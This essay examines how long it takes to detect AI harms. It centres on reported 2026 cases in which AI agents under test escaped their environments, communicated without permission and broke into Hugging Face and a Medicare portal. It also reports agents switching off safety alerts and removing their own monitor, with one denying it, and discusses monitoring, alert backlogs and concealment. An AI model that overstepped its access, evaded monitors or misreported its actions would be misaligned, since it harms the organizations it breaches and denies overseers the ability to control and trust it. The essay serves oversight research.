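In 2026 several companies found that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. The best documented case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The dates show how long each company took to notice an incident and, where known, how long it then took to disclose it.

| Incident | First harm | Company recognized it | Company told the victim | Company's role became public |
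|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, three organizations | April | Not established | Not established | 30 July |
| Google | May | Not established | Not established | September |

OpenAI took 9 days to recognize the Hugging Face intrusion and disclosed it a day later. The Medicare case went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and the public learned of it at least 43 days after that. The Anthropic and Google incidents became public after roughly three to five months, which is about how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. The known dates don't show how much of that time passed before the companies noticed.

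Nine days is a short lag, but OpenAI had warning signs well before the harm began. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led staff to the same activity on 27 June, and that they decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over damage to one of its own services, but the leaders handling it did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. Tests resumed two days later. As with complaints about Robodebt, different people held pieces of evidence that nobody had put together.

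Hugging Face's response to the intrusion helped OpenAI recognize its role. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked for some credentials to be revoked, learned that they already had been, and realized that its agents were behind the attack.

OpenAI then asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to independently review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review could reveal much about the attack itself, but it excluded the late May observation and the 27 June decision, which matter most for explaining why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

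### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had already built software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on the tests involved. It now monitors all training runs and evaluations of this kind for its most capable models. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued while its meaning was unclear.

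When OpenAI replayed the July activity, its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is limited evidence because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its monitors on the same kinds of behaviour. A new incident in September was a better test. The monitoring flagged a model's unauthorized internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

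EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarizes further changes that OpenAI described on 18 November. The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Employees can flag incidents for public disclosure, and an internal safety group settles disagreements about whether to disclose them.

Two days earlier, California had sued the company. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that the state also claims OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and no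 court has ruled on the claims.

If the state's numbers are right, OpenAI knew about at least 52 incidents that the public did not. Better monitoring would not close that gap, and other developers can't learn from incidents that one company keeps to itself. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta also reported intrusions by its models in the following weeks. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted both companies to look, although the dates alone are not proof.

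### Whether people act on a warning

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favours halting the development of more capable general AI, lists what a warning shot needs to work. It must come early enough for people to react, and it must be sudden, surprising and vivid. People must attribute it to AI and become hostile to further AI development instead of more enthusiastic. Someone must also have a suitable policy ready.

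A failure that surfaces after a year does poorly on several of these counts. By the time people hear about it, the system may no longer be in use, and they may already be used to similar harms. The Hugging Face intrusion did much better because it had a clear date and a clear link to AI. It led to pauses, new safeguards and a lawsuit. AI companies also signed a non-binding agreement with the White House.

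A harm can also be obvious while its cause stays hidden. The essay's example is a pandemic that someone started with help from AI. Everyone would notice the disease, but investigators might never learn that AI was involved, so the detection lag might never end. The essay concludes that we may well never get a warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

Others doubt that even a prompt and well-understood warning would slow a race between developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both sides equally. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of disaster is 10 percent whoever wins, and a warning shot raises its estimate of the loss from a disaster from 1,000 units to 10,000. Its expected loss rises from 100 to 1,000 whether it wins or loses, so it has as much reason to race as before.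 If it instead thinks the chance is 10 percent if it wins but 20 percent if its rival wins, the warning makes winning more attractive, because the expected loss it avoids by winning rises from 100 to 1,000.

That conclusion depends on the warning changing only the developers' beliefs. According to the paper itself, a severe enough event could lead governments to impose liability, which would change what the winner gains.

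People's beliefs may not change much either. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked sceptics how they would react to a series of failures that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. They said their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent, which more than doubles it but from a very low starting point. People might react more strongly to a real event than they predict when imagining one.

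Researchers could avoid some of the delay by deliberately creating a warning in a controlled experiment, where they know when the failure begins and are watching for it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how to set up controlled scenarios that would convince decision-makers. Sceptics can still object that the experiment produced the behaviour.

### Loud failures, logs and staged access

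Some serious failures go unnoticed, although defenders of iterative deployment can argue that the failures that matter most are hard to miss. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers, but the Australian government's systems missed the intrusion into the Medicare portal. Serious failures of other kinds have also been silent. Bajaj rated 30 of the 36 public incidents (83 percent) as critical or high in severity. Only 6 were less serious, so at least 13 of the 19 silent failures must have been critical or high. The sample is too small to show how common such failures are.

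Developers can also search their logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and one discovery can end many lags at once if it shows staff what to search for. Until then, the logs may contain a lot of evidence that nobody recognizes. Logs also record what a system did, not what happened to people afterwards, so a search cannot reveal that a refused applicant would have repaid her loan. Sidhu and colleagues argue more broadly that no single organization can see every sign of harm, so automated detection by the developer is necessary but not sufficient.

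Someone also has to read the alerts. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic has reported that its reviews almost always take place within a week, and within a few days early in a deployment. A surge of alerts could make reviews much slower. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 alerts a day and 80 normally arrive. If 300 a day arrive for ten days, the backlog reaches 2,000, and the last alert of the surge waits 20 days. Once arrivals return to normal, reviewers can clear only 20 alerts a day from the backlog, so clearing it takes 100 days. The paper suggests that governments track review times as an early sign that human oversight is failing.

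Staged access is the strongest reply because it limits harm even before anyone notices a fault. Suppose a fault causes one harmful event a week for every 10,000 users and takes 17 weeks to detect. It would cause 1,700 events in that time if the system had a million users, but only 8 or 9 if access were limited to 5,000. If the company saw no problem after six weeks and opened the system to all million users, the total would be about 1,100. Staged access works best when each stage lasts longer than the lag, and few companies would wait 117 days at every stage, let alone 485.

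A small first stage also makes rare faults harder to find, as in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update. With 5,000 users, the company in this example would need about six weeks for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful event. In the Hugging Face case, limits on public access could not have contained the model that drove the attack, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

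### Systems that hide their faults

All these replies depend on the system not working against the people checking it. In October 2026, one OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts, and another removed its own monitor and then denied doing so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Staff discovered both cases within weeks, so neither is an example of successful concealment, and an agent that did hide its actions successfully would not appear on any list of incidents.

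A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when a system can hide its faults. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a serious fault. If a check that finds 90 percent of such faults comes back clean, the probability falls to about 1 percent. If the system hides the fault so well that the check would find it only 10 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 9 percent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that tests probably overstate how well monitoring works in practice, because AI models and human reviewers both behave differently when they suspect a test.

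A developer in this position needs evidence of safety that does not depend on waiting for failures. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any major training run of the kind it had paused. The long-term aim is a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in other safety-critical industries. This would partly answer Brundage, because the developer would have to show that continuing is safe. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power.

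### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Iterative deployment is meant to avoid this dilemma by exposing the harm while the technology is still easy to change.

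Detection lag makes the dilemma worse because people keep building around a system while its faults are hidden. Some of the hospitals that kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model may have done so because it had good local results, but replacing software that staff and other systems rely on is also a burden.

Collingridge's answer was to favour technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply once they discover a mistake. OpenAI made this kind of correction when it returned to the earlier GPT-4o. To do the same for a fault that takes 485 days to surface, an operator would have to keep a replacement ready, and avoid making the system indispensable, for at least that long.
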